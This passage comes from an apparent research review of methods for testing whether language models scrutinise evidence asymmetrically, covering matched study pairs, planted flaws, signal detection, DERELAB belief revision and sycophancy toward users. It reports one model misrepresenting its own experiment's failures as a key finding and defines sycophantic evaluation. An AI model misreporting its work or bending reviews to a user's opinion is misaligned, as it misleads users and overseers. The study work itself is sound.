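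So the changed verdicts can't show bias by themselves. One of the group's other observations is more telling, if its reading of the answers is right. When the charts had a US label, models recast established forensic methods as claims circulating online, though they had often cited such methods in support of their suspicions when there was no label. Whether a method has passed peer review doesn't depend on which election the charts show. A better test of the verdicts would keep the Georgia label on both versions and change which candidate benefits from the suspicious cluster. (Changing the named author of an argument raises a similar difficulty, because a name can be evidence of expertise.)

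### Reversing one reported result

The wage-subsidy pair keeps the topic and method but reverses one finding. This design is the most natural for testing a model that reviews papers, but the tester has to change every number that depends on the finding.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the researchers took the clearest result in favour of a biological hypothesis and built its opposite. For drug experiments, they flipped the signs of the change in a gene's activity and of the test statistic, but left the p-value (a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result) alone. For experiments that switch genes off, a second number depends on the first, so they changed the second to match. They left out studies linking genes to traits in human populations because the catalogue they used doesn't record failures to find a link, so they had no realistic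 opposite to build.

Each model then received the supporting result alone, the reversed result alone, and both together. If a model combines evidence consistently, the two results together should shift its log-odds by the sum of their separate shifts. The actual shift differed from that sum by an average of 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5, and 7.54 for Qwen3, an older open model answering without reasoning.

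A good score here doesn't rule out asymmetric scrutiny. If a model moves up 8 decibans for the supporting result, down 2 for the reversed one and up 6 for the pair, its updates are consistent because the two separate movements add up to the combined one, but it still moves four times as far for the supporting result as for the reversed one. Detecting the asymmetry requires comparing the two separate movements, and these texts would be well suited to that.

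Reversing the conclusion also makes one version more surprising than the other, and that alone justifies rating the studies' reliability differently. If the tester starts from a real abstract, the model may have memorized the original result, so it is safer to invent the study.

### Topics nobody has an opinion on

A tester could go further and invent the topic, for example by asking a model whether a made-up compound lowers levels of a made-up protein. Koehler gave people beliefs about fictitious issues before they rated studies.

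Inventing the topic removes most of a model's reasons to prefer one answer, so the tester has to supply a reason, for example by showing the model three studies that all find a benefit before presenting a matched pair. Because all the model's information about the compound is in the prompt, the tester can work out roughly what the model's belief should be. Some of the prior remains, because the model has learned that most candidate drugs fail and that published trials usually report success, so it can have expectations even about a compound that doesn't exist.

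Nobody seems to have used this design to look for asymmetric scrutiny in a language model. It may be more useful as a control, because if a model is harsher on "lowers" than on "raises" when the protein is imaginary, politics can't be the reason.

### Planting flaws

The designs so far don't give the tester a right answer about a study's quality. If a model lists six flaws in one version and two in the other, it might be too harsh on the first or too lenient on the second. To find out which, the tester can put a flaw into the study and see whether the model finds it.

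*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests automated reviewing with planted flaws. The researchers edited high-quality papers to break their research logic, then measured how much the reviews changed. A reliable reviewer should, on average, be more critical of the flawed versions. Testing for asymmetric scrutiny would also require reversing the conclusion of both the sound and flawed versions, making four versions of each paper.

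*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) is probably the closest anyone has come to reversing a conclusion while holding the evidence fixed. It asked models to judge whether C or C++ functions were vulnerable to attack. Each function came in a vulnerable version and a patched one, along with notes that appeared to come from an automated code checker. Some notes were false assurances, which claimed that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, and others were false alarms, which claimed that a patched function lacked the check it contained. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so the amount and placement of the notes stayed the same.

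DeepSeek's chat model recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. False alarms, however, made it more accurate on the patched functions. It correctly cleared 67% of them with true notes and 79% with false alarms, because an alarm led it to look for the check and find it. Across models, answers disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

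Liu and Gao noticed that comparing accuracy can mislead, because a false alarm can hardly change the verdicts of a model that already calls nearly every function vulnerable. They therefore measured how far false assurances and false alarms each moved verdicts towards what they claimed, relative to true notes, and subtracted the shift for alarms from the shift for assurances. For the DeepSeek model, false assurances moved verdicts about 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them about 12 points away from "vulnerable", a difference of 23 points. In a replication on seven other models, the average difference was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

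This is asymmetric scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the models prefer code to be safe, since several of them leaned heavily towards calling code vulnerable. A simpler explanation is that a warning gives the model something to look for, while an assurance suggests there is no need to look. Reviews of scientific papers could have the same problem. Whichever conclusion the paper supports, a model might be more likely to check "the analysis did not adjust for age" than "the analysis adjusted for all relevant factors". Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Checking each note in a separate call and then showing the model which ones had failed raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, though the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

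### Making both messages equally expected

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, neutralised the prior instead of estimating it. Participants answered questions with numerical answers, such as what the US murder rate was in 2016, given that it was 54 per million people in 2008. They gave the median of their belief, the number they thought was equally likely to be above or below the truth. Then they got a message that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came at random from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants didn't know which source they had, and had to say how likely it was to be True News.

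True News says "greater" only if the answer is above the guess, and Fake News says it only if the answer is below. Bayes' rule therefore gives

odds of True News after "greater" = odds before × P(answer above guess) / P(answer below guess)

and since the guess is the participant's own median, the fraction is 0.5/0.5, or 1. The same goes for "less". A fair participant learns nothing about the source from either message and should trust both equally, however strong their political beliefs are.

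Thaler recruited about 1,000 Americans online and asked them about nine politicised topics, including crime, refugees and climate change. Participants thought that messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6. They trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than messages favouring their party and more than messages against it. A replication a year later gave similar results. Half of the participants also gave a second guess. These guesses moved away from the average guess more often than towards it, although the messages contained no information about which source to believe.

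This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than anything in the 1979 capital punishment experiment. Its main weakness is that participants have no study to criticise, so it measures whether people trust a welcome message more but not whether they look harder for flaws in an unwelcome one.

There seems to be no published run on language models, though one would be inexpensive. The main obstacle is that models remember many of the answers. If a model knows the 2016 murder rate, it has no median in the required sense, and the message just tests its memory. The questions should therefore be about obscure quantities or events after the model's training data ends. The tester should also check the median by asking, in new conversations, how likely the answer is to be above that number, and drop any question where the reply is far from 50%. The tester doesn't need to tell the model that the number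 was its own guess, which might make it defensive or deferential for other reasons.

The same method can make two studies equally surprising to a model. If the model's median estimate is that a wage subsidy raises employment by one point, with about the same uncertainty on both sides, then a study that finds a gain of six points and one that finds a loss of four are both five points from its estimate. A fair model should rate the two studies about equally and move its estimate equally far towards each. But the effects are no longer the same size, and some readers find bigger effects more impressive, so it is worth also running the ordinary pair, with a gain and a loss of six points.

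### A worked protocol

The following design combines the best parts of those above to test whether a model judges flaws less harshly in studies whose conclusions favor one political side.

1. Choose 24 topics. On eight, the political left would welcome a positive effect, on eight the right would, and on eight nobody much cares (whether coating carrot seeds helps them germinate, say). The neutral topics pick up general habits, such as distrust of any study that reports a fall.
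2. Ask for the prior in separate conversations, many times. For each topic, get the median and the values that the model thinks have a 25% and a 75% chance of exceeding the truth. Drop topics where these are lopsided.
3. Write four versions of each study: sound with a result above the median, sound with one below, and the same two with a planted flaw. Write each in three different wordings.
4. Show the model one text per conversation, so that it can't compare them, and repeat each text ten times.
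5. Ask whether the study has the planted flaw, for a quality rating, and for a new probability that the effect exceeds the median. Use a different conversation for each question, since a model that has just listed flaws may adjust its probability to match.

That makes 24 × 4 × 3 × 10, or 2,880, conversations for each question.

Many flaws weaken one conclusion more than its opposite, so the flaw must be chosen carefully. If unemployed people are more likely to drop out of the subsidy group, the study will overstate the benefit. That makes a reported gain less credible and a reported loss, if anything, more credible. A lottery that caseworkers could override would be a fairer choice, because they might have biased the result in either direction by favoring the most promising applicants or the neediest.

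For the ratings, the thing to look at is the interaction: whether the flaw costs a study more when its conclusion goes one way than when it goes the other. Some invented averages:

| | Sound | Flawed | Cost of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of six points | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss of four points | 7.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The two sound studies get similar ratings, so a test without planted flaws would have found very little. But the same broken lottery lowers the unwelcome study's rating by 3.5 points and the welcome study's by only 1. The interaction is the difference between these drops, 2.5 points. The tester would average this interaction over the political topics, coding each by which side would welcome the result, and check that no similar interaction appears on the neutral topics. For the probabilities, they would compare how far the two sound versions move the model's log-odds.

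The margin of error should be based on the variation between topics. The 2,880 conversations aren't independent observations, because ten answers to the same text are mostly evidence about that text. If the effect comes from three of the 24 topics, more runs on the same topics won't show that it holds generally.

### Catching flaws and alleging them

The answers about the planted flaw need a different analysis. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that the model catches the flaw in 80% of the flawed unwelcome studies and 60% of the flawed welcome ones, but also alleges it in 30% of the sound unwelcome studies and 10% of the sound welcome ones. The higher catch rate doesn't show that the model reads unwelcome studies more carefully, because the model also alleges the flaw more often in unwelcome studies that don't have it.

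Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that could be going on. One is discrimination, meaning how well the model tells flawed studies from sound ones. The other is its readiness to allege a flaw when it isn't sure. Write z(p) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

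d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

measures discrimination, and

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

measures caution. A higher c means that the model needs more convincing before it alleges a flaw.

| | Unwelcome studies | Welcome studies |
|---|---|---|
| Alleges the flaw when it is there | 80% | 60% |
| Alleges the flaw when it isn't | 30% | 10% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.37 | 1.53 |
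| Caution, c | −0.16 | 0.51 |

Discrimination (d′) is about the same for both groups of studies, if anything slightly better for the welcome ones. Nearly all the difference is in how readily the model alleges a flaw (c). If each percentage came from 200 separate studies, the gap in d′ would be smaller than its standard error of 0.20, while the gap in c would be more than six times its standard error of 0.10.

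Someone who looked only for an interaction in the raw percentages would miss this result, because the flaw raises the rate of allegations by 50 points in both columns. The asymmetry is the 20-point difference between the columns, which appears in both rows.

Unequal readiness to see flaws isn't always unfair, because a surprising result can be a reason to suspect a hidden flaw. Under the theory's usual assumptions, and if missing a flaw is as bad as imagining one, the thresholds in the table would suit a reader who thought the odds of a flaw were 2.7 times higher in the unwelcome studies. The reader in the earlier worked example, who was 90% sure of H, could justify a ratio of about six for hidden flaws. So the ratio of 2.7 would be suspicious only if the text itself settled whether there was a flaw, or if the two results were equally surprising, which is why the protocol centres them on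 the model's median.

### Other explanations for a gap

Even with these precautions, a model can treat the two halves of a pair differently for reasons unrelated to whether it favors a conclusion or rates it as likely.

**The form of the question.** People tend to agree with survey statements, whatever they say. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five older models for the same tendency, using nine tasks based on legal texts. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

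The English counts suggest a slightly different reading, that GPT-4o was reluctant to endorse whichever description it was asked about. When it had to choose between two descriptions, it picked the first 2,129 times out of 3,394. Asked whether it agreed with the first, it said "yes" 1,417 times. Asked whether it disagreed, it said "no", which means the same thing, 1,476 times. If it simply favored "no", that last count should have been above 2,129. Either habit would spoil a test that always asks "Does the subsidy raise employment?", because the natural answer is "yes" after one version and "no" after the other. Half the questions should therefore ask whether the subsidy lowers employment.

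*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that models which grade text react much more to negative cues than to positive ones. GPT-4.1 lowered its scores by 0.35 to 0.58 standard deviations for negative cues and hardly changed them for positive cues such as signs of prestige. The pattern persisted when stricter instructions brought the average score down from about 8.5 to 5.5, so a ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain it. A model might therefore mark down a study that finds falling employment because the result sounds bad. Including topics where the unwelcome result is good news, such as a disliked policy that cut poverty, would help separate this effect from bias against unwelcome conclusions.

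**Confident wording.** Testers often use a language model to write the reversed version, and it may hedge a surprising result. That hedging could itself change how a model rates the evidence. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident and a less confident style without changing the content, then gave both versions to six model reviewers. The confident version got the higher score between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most affected, scoring 21% of the papers above the acceptance threshold only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

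Hedges seem to cause most of the drop in scores. In follow-up tests with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from all three, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect. The rewriting might also have changed the content slightly, though Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked for this in several ways. On an automated measure of factual consistency, where 1 is perfect, the cautious versions scored 0.895, or 0.935 with the hedges removed. Someone building matched pairs should at least count the hedges in both versions. They could also rewrite one version in several styles and see how far the score moves, as in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which applies this check to models that judge research ideas. If a change of style moves the score as much as a change of direction does, the direction effect is weak evidence of asymmetric scrutiny.

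Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then reran the comparison with nothing changed. The temperature was zero, which doesn't always remove randomness in practice. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

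An average gap of zero between welcome and unwelcome studies doesn't show that a model is even-handed, because it could be harsh on one party's studies about immigration and on the other party's studies about taxes. Yorke found that repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily better ones. When GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict, without reasoning first, its outcomes changed between reruns on 2% to 7% of prompts instead of about 20%, but it called far more ties.

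If both studies appear in one conversation, their order may matter. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tested this by moving the same result to different places in a list of ten. When the result came first, Qwen3 without reasoning gave odds about 17% higher, Claude Opus 5 gave odds about 6% lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. These effects are small, and presenting each study in a separate conversation avoids them.

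If a model declines to rate unwelcome studies, or only the most provocative ones, the remaining ratings are a skewed sample. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the materials from four political psychology experiments and excluded a model from an experiment if more than a tenth of its answers were missing in any condition. This removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, including all four for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The amount of missing data also depended on what information the models received, so the remaining answers aren't a random selection. A tester should report refusals separately for each of the four versions and check whether the result would hold if every refusal were counted as a harsh review, or as a kind one.

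A model trained on text about motivated numeracy may recognise a table about handguns as a test and answer with unusual care. It may also remember the real paper behind a reversed abstract. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used only reviewer models whose training data ended before 2026, so that the data couldn't include the conference's acceptance decisions. The bigger risk with invented studies is that they look invented. A tester can ask the model in a separate conversation what the text seems to be for, then check whether the asymmetry is any larger for the studies the model takes to be real.

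## Preferring evidence that fits the model's own belief

Belief-consistent evaluation means rating evidence more highly because it agrees with what the evaluator already believes. In a language model, this is easy to confuse with reasonable use of knowledge from training. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that Paris was the capital of the Kingdom of France, and then reads a passage claiming that the capital was Néma, a town in Mauritania. Suppose too that such a passage is 20 times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false. The odds on Paris should fall from 999 to 1 to about 50 to 1, so a model that gives the passage its full weight should still be 98% sure of Paris.

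So a model that keeps its answer isn't necessarily biased. To find out whether it is, a tester has to either measure its updates in both directions, as with any matched pair, or use questions on which training gives the model no reason to prefer either answer.

### Passages that contradict a model's memory

The Néma passage comes from an early study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which asked eight models factual questions and had each model write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage for a rival answer. The researchers dropped questions if either passage didn't support its answer, or if the model changed its answer after reading its own passage. They then showed the models various mixtures of passages and counted how often each model chose its original answer over the rival.

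On questions about particular people, places and works, GPT-4 chose its remembered answer only 9% of the time when it saw two passages for the rival answer, 65% when it saw one passage for each answer, and 75% when it saw two for each. Equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a fair reader would keep the remembered answer nearly every time. By that standard GPT-4 relied on its memory too little, so it is doubtful that its preference for the remembered answer was a strong confirmation bias, as Xie and colleagues called it. ChatGPT relied on its memory even less, choosing the remembered answer 43% of the time when it saw one passage for each. The 9% result is more worrying, because two invented passages could usually get GPT-4 to abandon an answer it had seemed sure of.

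Earlier researchers had found models much more resistant to contrary evidence, apparently because of how they wrote that evidence. They swapped one name for another, which produced errors such as placing the Washington Monument in "London, USA's capital". When Xie and colleagues tried this method, models often ignored the altered text, reasonably, since it was incoherent. Poorly written contrary evidence can therefore make a model look biased toward its own belief when it is only reacting to the incoherence.

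Kim and colleagues took a passage supporting the correct answer and added negated versions of half of its sentences. GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions was 94.3% with the original passage and 94.5% with the negated sentences added, and its accuracy hardly changed either. Even adding as many negated sentences as true ones made little difference. Kim and colleagues think models favour context that matches their knowledge, perhaps because their training data contains mostly correct explanations and few conflicting ones.

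The arithmetic results point to a different explanation. Without a worked solution, GPT-4o answered only 24% of the maths problems correctly, though it reported 92% confidence. When given a solution that included contradictory steps, it answered 96% correctly. A model that preferred evidence for its own beliefs would have treated the contradictions as grounds to keep its wrong answers. GPT-4o seems instead to have worked out which steps made sense. That ability could also explain the science results, at least on questions where the model could tell which sentences were true.

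### DERELAB's rules and exceptions

All of these results are hard to interpret because a tester can't easily say how much a model should trust its memory. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) mostly avoids this problem by generating conversations about made-up objects. The benchmark tests defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until something overrides it. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird can conclude that Tweety flies, but should take that back on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

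A program generates a graph whose nodes are objects and properties and whose links are rules or facts. It gives the objects nonsense names, fills in the properties and turns each link into a sentence. A simple conversation might start with three sentences: the Zibber is a tool, tools are generally made of titanium, and things made of titanium are generally heavy. The program asks whether the Zibber is heavy, and the right answer is "yes". It then reveals another link, for example that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about titanium, which changes the right answer to "no", and asks again.

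The program computes the answer after each new sentence, so no human has to label it. It follows the paths from the object to the property, using only the links it has revealed so far. A fact about the object itself overrides anything the object would inherit from its category, and a rule about a narrow category overrides one about a broader category. If two paths conflict and neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown".

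The example above is what Sadhu and colleagues call default reasoning, a chain of rules about what is generally true. These conversations also contain irrelevant facts and disputes between two experts, one described as more reliable. If the more reliable expert has already confirmed a link, the other's denial does not overturn it. The other type, inheritance reasoning, uses a hierarchy of categories. A property passes down from a category to everything below it unless a sentence blocks it, and the model must tell whether the block is on the object's own branch or a neighbouring one.

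The full set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models on it, running one of them, Qwen3-32B, both with and without extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They told every model to reply with one word.

To measure bias, they picked out the updates that arrived when the model's last answer was "yes", whether or not that answer was correct. Some of these updates strengthened the conclusion and others weakened it. Then

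bias gap = accuracy after strengthening updates − accuracy after weakening updates

GPT-5.1 was right after 97.0% of strengthening updates and 3.5% of weakening ones in default reasoning, a gap of 0.935.

| Model | Default: right after strengthening | Default: right after weakening | Default: gap | Inheritance: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
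| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8% | 38.1% | 0.597 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 0.364 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.082 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.007 | 0.307 |

Sadhu and colleagues could test 19 of the 20 combinations of model and reasoning type for statistical significance, and the gap was significant in 17. They left out GPT-5-mini on inheritance because it made no errors after strengthening updates. One of the significant gaps, for the thinking version of Qwen3-32B on default reasoning, is 0.008, which is too small to matter. Still, 16 of the 20 gaps are 0.08 or larger, and most are much larger.

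The gap shows that these models often fail to take back a "yes", but not that they hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. After a strengthening update, the right answer is normally still "yes". A model that ignored every update would therefore treat both kinds identically and still have a gap of 1, the largest possible, because its unchanged "yes" would be right after every strengthening update and wrong after every weakening one.

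Examining the reverse case, in which the model has said "no" and an update should change the answer to "yes", would help, but Sadhu and colleagues left such updates out of their analysis. If models were just as slow to give up a "no", the problem would be general inertia, whereas giving it up readily would look more like a bias toward "yes". Testing whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief next changes could also help.

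### Recognising that a conclusion is weaker

In the default conversations, the model also had to say after each update whether the new sentence had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the weakening updates but gave the right revised answer after only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues describe these models as knowing but not outputting, since they identify the update as weakening the conclusion but still answer "yes".

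If that is right, the fault lies in what the models do after evaluating the evidence. A more mundane explanation is that the models often answered "unknown". The accuracy figures count "unknown" as an error when the right answer is "no", but a change from "yes" to "unknown" fits naturally with judging that the update weakened the conclusion.

GPT-5-mini's other results fit this explanation fairly well. Sadhu and colleagues also counted how often a model ended on its first answer although the correct answer had changed along the way. GPT-5.1 did this in 43% of such cases and Qwen3-32B in 48%, but GPT-5-mini did so in only 2%, which would be strange if it simply kept answering "yes". The instructions may matter too. For inheritance, Sadhu and colleagues told models to answer "no" if a sentence blocks the property and "unknown" if they can't determine the answer, and GPT-5-mini was right after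 99.7% of weakening updates. For default reasoning, they only asked whether the information supports the hypothesis and listed the three permitted answers. A Zibber that isn't titanium might be heavy for some other reason, so "unknown" is a reasonable reply. Counting how many of the wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown" would settle whether this explanation is right.

The explanation is stronger for Llama-3.1-70B, which Sadhu and colleagues found to answer "unknown" very often. Its 85% also overstates its understanding. When the conclusion had already failed and the next sentence sounded negative but was irrelevant, Llama-3.1-70B still labeled it as weakening the conclusion 84% of the time, probably because of words like "not" and "exception". GPT-5-mini made this mistake only 7% of the time, so its labels are more likely to reflect understanding.

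GPT-5.1 still did badly, even allowing for this. It labelled only 64% of the weakening updates correctly, and it often ended on its first answer when it should have changed it. Confusion alone can't explain its 3.5% accuracy, because picking one of the three words at random would be right about a third of the time.

### Extended thinking and question order

Comparing Qwen3-32B with and without thinking is the most informative part of the experiment because both versions use the same network with the same training. With thinking, accuracy after weakening updates in default reasoning rose from 31% to 87%, and the gap fell from 0.670 to 0.008, though about a seventh of that fall came from lower accuracy after strengthening updates. Even so, Qwen3-32B's failure to revise its answers wasn't due to a fixed reluctance to give up a belief, since working through the rules nearly removed it. GPT-5-mini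 also reasons before answering and still had a gap of 0.668, but this is weaker counterevidence if many of its errors were "unknown".

Sadhu and colleagues also reran six models with the two questions swapped, so that the model labelled the update before it said whether the conclusion held. They suspected that the good labels were partly hindsight, because a model that has just changed its answer from "yes" to "no" can infer from that change that the update weakened the conclusion. The results supported this. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling weakening updates fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's (without thinking) fell from 80% to 41%. GPT-5-mini wasn't among the six, so it is unknown how much its 95% accuracy depends on the order of the questions.

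The bias gap mostly grew in the new order. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.670 to 0.816, and Gemma-4-MoE, which had seemed unbiased in default reasoning, went from −0.007 to 0.259. Sadhu and colleagues think that answering the main question first prompts reasoning that helps the model both answer it and label the update. Alternatively, a wrong label may mislead the model. Gemma-4-MoE mislabelled 71% of the weakening updates in the new order, and after a model writes "no effect", repeating its earlier "yes" is consistent with that label. Either way, whether a model appears even-handed can depend on what it was asked to write first.

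### Hiding the model's first answer

Models can see their earlier answers throughout a DERELAB conversation. An earlier study by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), also tested models that couldn't see theirs. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then passed on advice from a fictitious second language model, with a stated accuracy from 50% (chance) to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. In half of the conditions, the researchers also hid the model's first answer.

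The design gives a matched pair because an adviser that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 2.3, whichever option it recommends. Kumaran and colleagues took the model's confidence from its token probabilities, adjusted these to match its accuracy as closely as possible, and compared its final confidence with what Bayes' rule gives. Most of their results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

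Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, these rates were 39% and 85%. The next table shows how many percentage points, on average, the model's final confidence in its first choice was above or below the Bayesian figure.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
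| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

With no advice, the model learned nothing new whether its first answer was shown or hidden, so the whole 21 points came from seeing its own answer, which is a bias towards its own choice. The −30 is a bias in the other direction. When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had about 1.1 times the proper effect. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch sides.

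Gemma changed its answers even in response to disagreement that should have had no effect. When the adviser was right only half the time, which the prompt described as random chance, and Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, Gemma still changed its answer in about half of the cases where it had been 77% confident.

Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the models don't show confirmation bias, at least in this setting. Gemma and GPT-4o did the opposite, giving extra weight to information that disagreed with them. The researchers couldn't get the probabilities they needed for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. One suggested cause is training on human ratings, which may teach models to give way when someone contradicts them. But deference alone doesn't explain the effect, because it would have given supporting advice too much influence as well.

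At the bottom right of the table, the two biases pull in opposite directions, so the model is only nine points too confident. A tester who looked only there would see a slightly stubborn model and miss that it overreacts both to the advice and to the sight of its own answer. After correcting for the boost from seeing the model's own answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice still had twice the effect it should have had.

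They then tried to find out why seeing the answer matters. To test whether the model merely copies whatever answer it sees, they gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and displayed the wrong choice as its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed the choice it had really made. The effect of seeing the answer was as strong when they invented the cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, so the model wasn't just favoring text in front of it over memory.

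The last experiment kept the displayed answer but told the model that the answer came from another model of similar size. The model changed its mind 33% of the time with the answer shown and 31% with it hidden, which is no real difference. So the same displayed answer strengthened the model's confidence only when the model took it to be its own.

### Judging one's own results

Evidence on how current models judge their own results is much less tidy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None of them reached the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

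An earlier summary of the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gives an example of a model being lenient towards its own results. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer looking for flaws would probably have asked about the token limit first.

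A model could make this mistake without favouring its own work. If it doesn't understand the effect of the token limit, it would misread the same failures in anyone's experiment. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to show GPT-6 Astra the same results credited to someone else. A single example is a reason to check current models for lenient self-review, but it can't show that they favour their own work.

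### Resistance, weak reasoning or attachment

A model might fail to revise its answer because it resists contrary evidence in general, because it doesn't work out what the evidence implies, or because having already given the answer makes it more likely to keep it.

General resistance fits the results worst. It predicts that contrary evidence will move a model too little even when its first answer is hidden, but Kumaran and colleagues found that such evidence moved models far too much. GPT-4 also readily abandoned answers from memory when all the passages contradicted them. These experiments tested older models with advice or made-up passages, and a newer model reviewing a scientific paper might be harder to move. But nothing in them suggests a general tendency to discount contrary evidence.

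Weak reasoning explains much of the DERELAB result. Without thinking, a model has to work out in one step what a new exception implies several links away, while a strengthening update only requires it to repeat "yes". Thinking helps most where that step is hardest, as it did for Qwen3-32B. But weak reasoning alone can't explain why GPT-5.1 was right only 3.5% of the time. Confusion would have scattered its answers, so something must have biased them in one direction.

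A model's attachment to its own earlier answer could explain this. The experiment in which the effect vanished when the answer belonged to another model is good evidence that such attachment exists, at least in a small model from 2025. The reasoning model o1-preview also kept its choice more often when that choice was visible, so the effect isn't limited to models that answer without thinking. But the thinking version of Qwen3-32B could see all its earlier answers and still revised most of them correctly. Most likely, models fall back on their earlier answers when they don't work out what an update implies.

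Because DERELAB's generator is public, it would be fairly easy to test whether the bias gap comes from the model's attachment to its earlier answers or from weak reasoning. A tester could run the same conversations with those answers deleted, and again with them credited to another model. The gap should shrink in both versions if attachment is responsible, and hardly change if weak reasoning is. Rewording half the questions so that the first correct answer is "no" would show whether the word "yes" contributes to the gap.

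Someone using a model to judge research may first ask it whether wage subsidies raise employment and then submit a study in the same conversation. The study may then contradict an answer the model has already given, which can't happen if the user submits it in a new conversation. Asking for the prior in a separate conversation, as in the protocol above, therefore measures how a model treats evidence in general. To measure how it treats evidence against something it has just told the user, a test has to ask for the prior in the same conversation.

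## Preferring evidence that fits the user's opinion

Users often reveal which result they hope for. Someone might submit the wage-subsidy study and remark that these schemes have always been a waste of money. If the model lists six flaws in the version that finds a gain and two in the version that finds a loss, and does the opposite for a user who likes subsidies, its standard depends on the user's opinion. This is a form of sycophancy, which means shifting an answer or evaluation toward the user's opinion further than that opinion warrants as evidence.

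Politeness doesn't count as preferring evidence that fits the user's opinion. A model can tell a nervous author that the lottery was a good idea and still report the same flaws and give the same rating as it would for anyone else. Following instructions usually doesn't count either. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a user who has to defend school uniforms in a debate and asks for talking points, where it seems fine to supply only one side. It contrasts this with a doctor who asks for a report recommending discharge because the patient's symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". If the model reads the symptoms differently, it should tell the doctor.

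Reasonable deference is harder to separate from sycophancy. A user who worked at the job centre may know that caseworkers overrode the lottery, which the paper doesn't mention. If the user says so, the model should trust the study less. Even a bare opinion can be weak evidence if people are more likely to hold it when it is true. So a review that changes with the user's opinion shows sycophancy only if the change is bigger than the user's words justify.

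### The same text, liked and disliked

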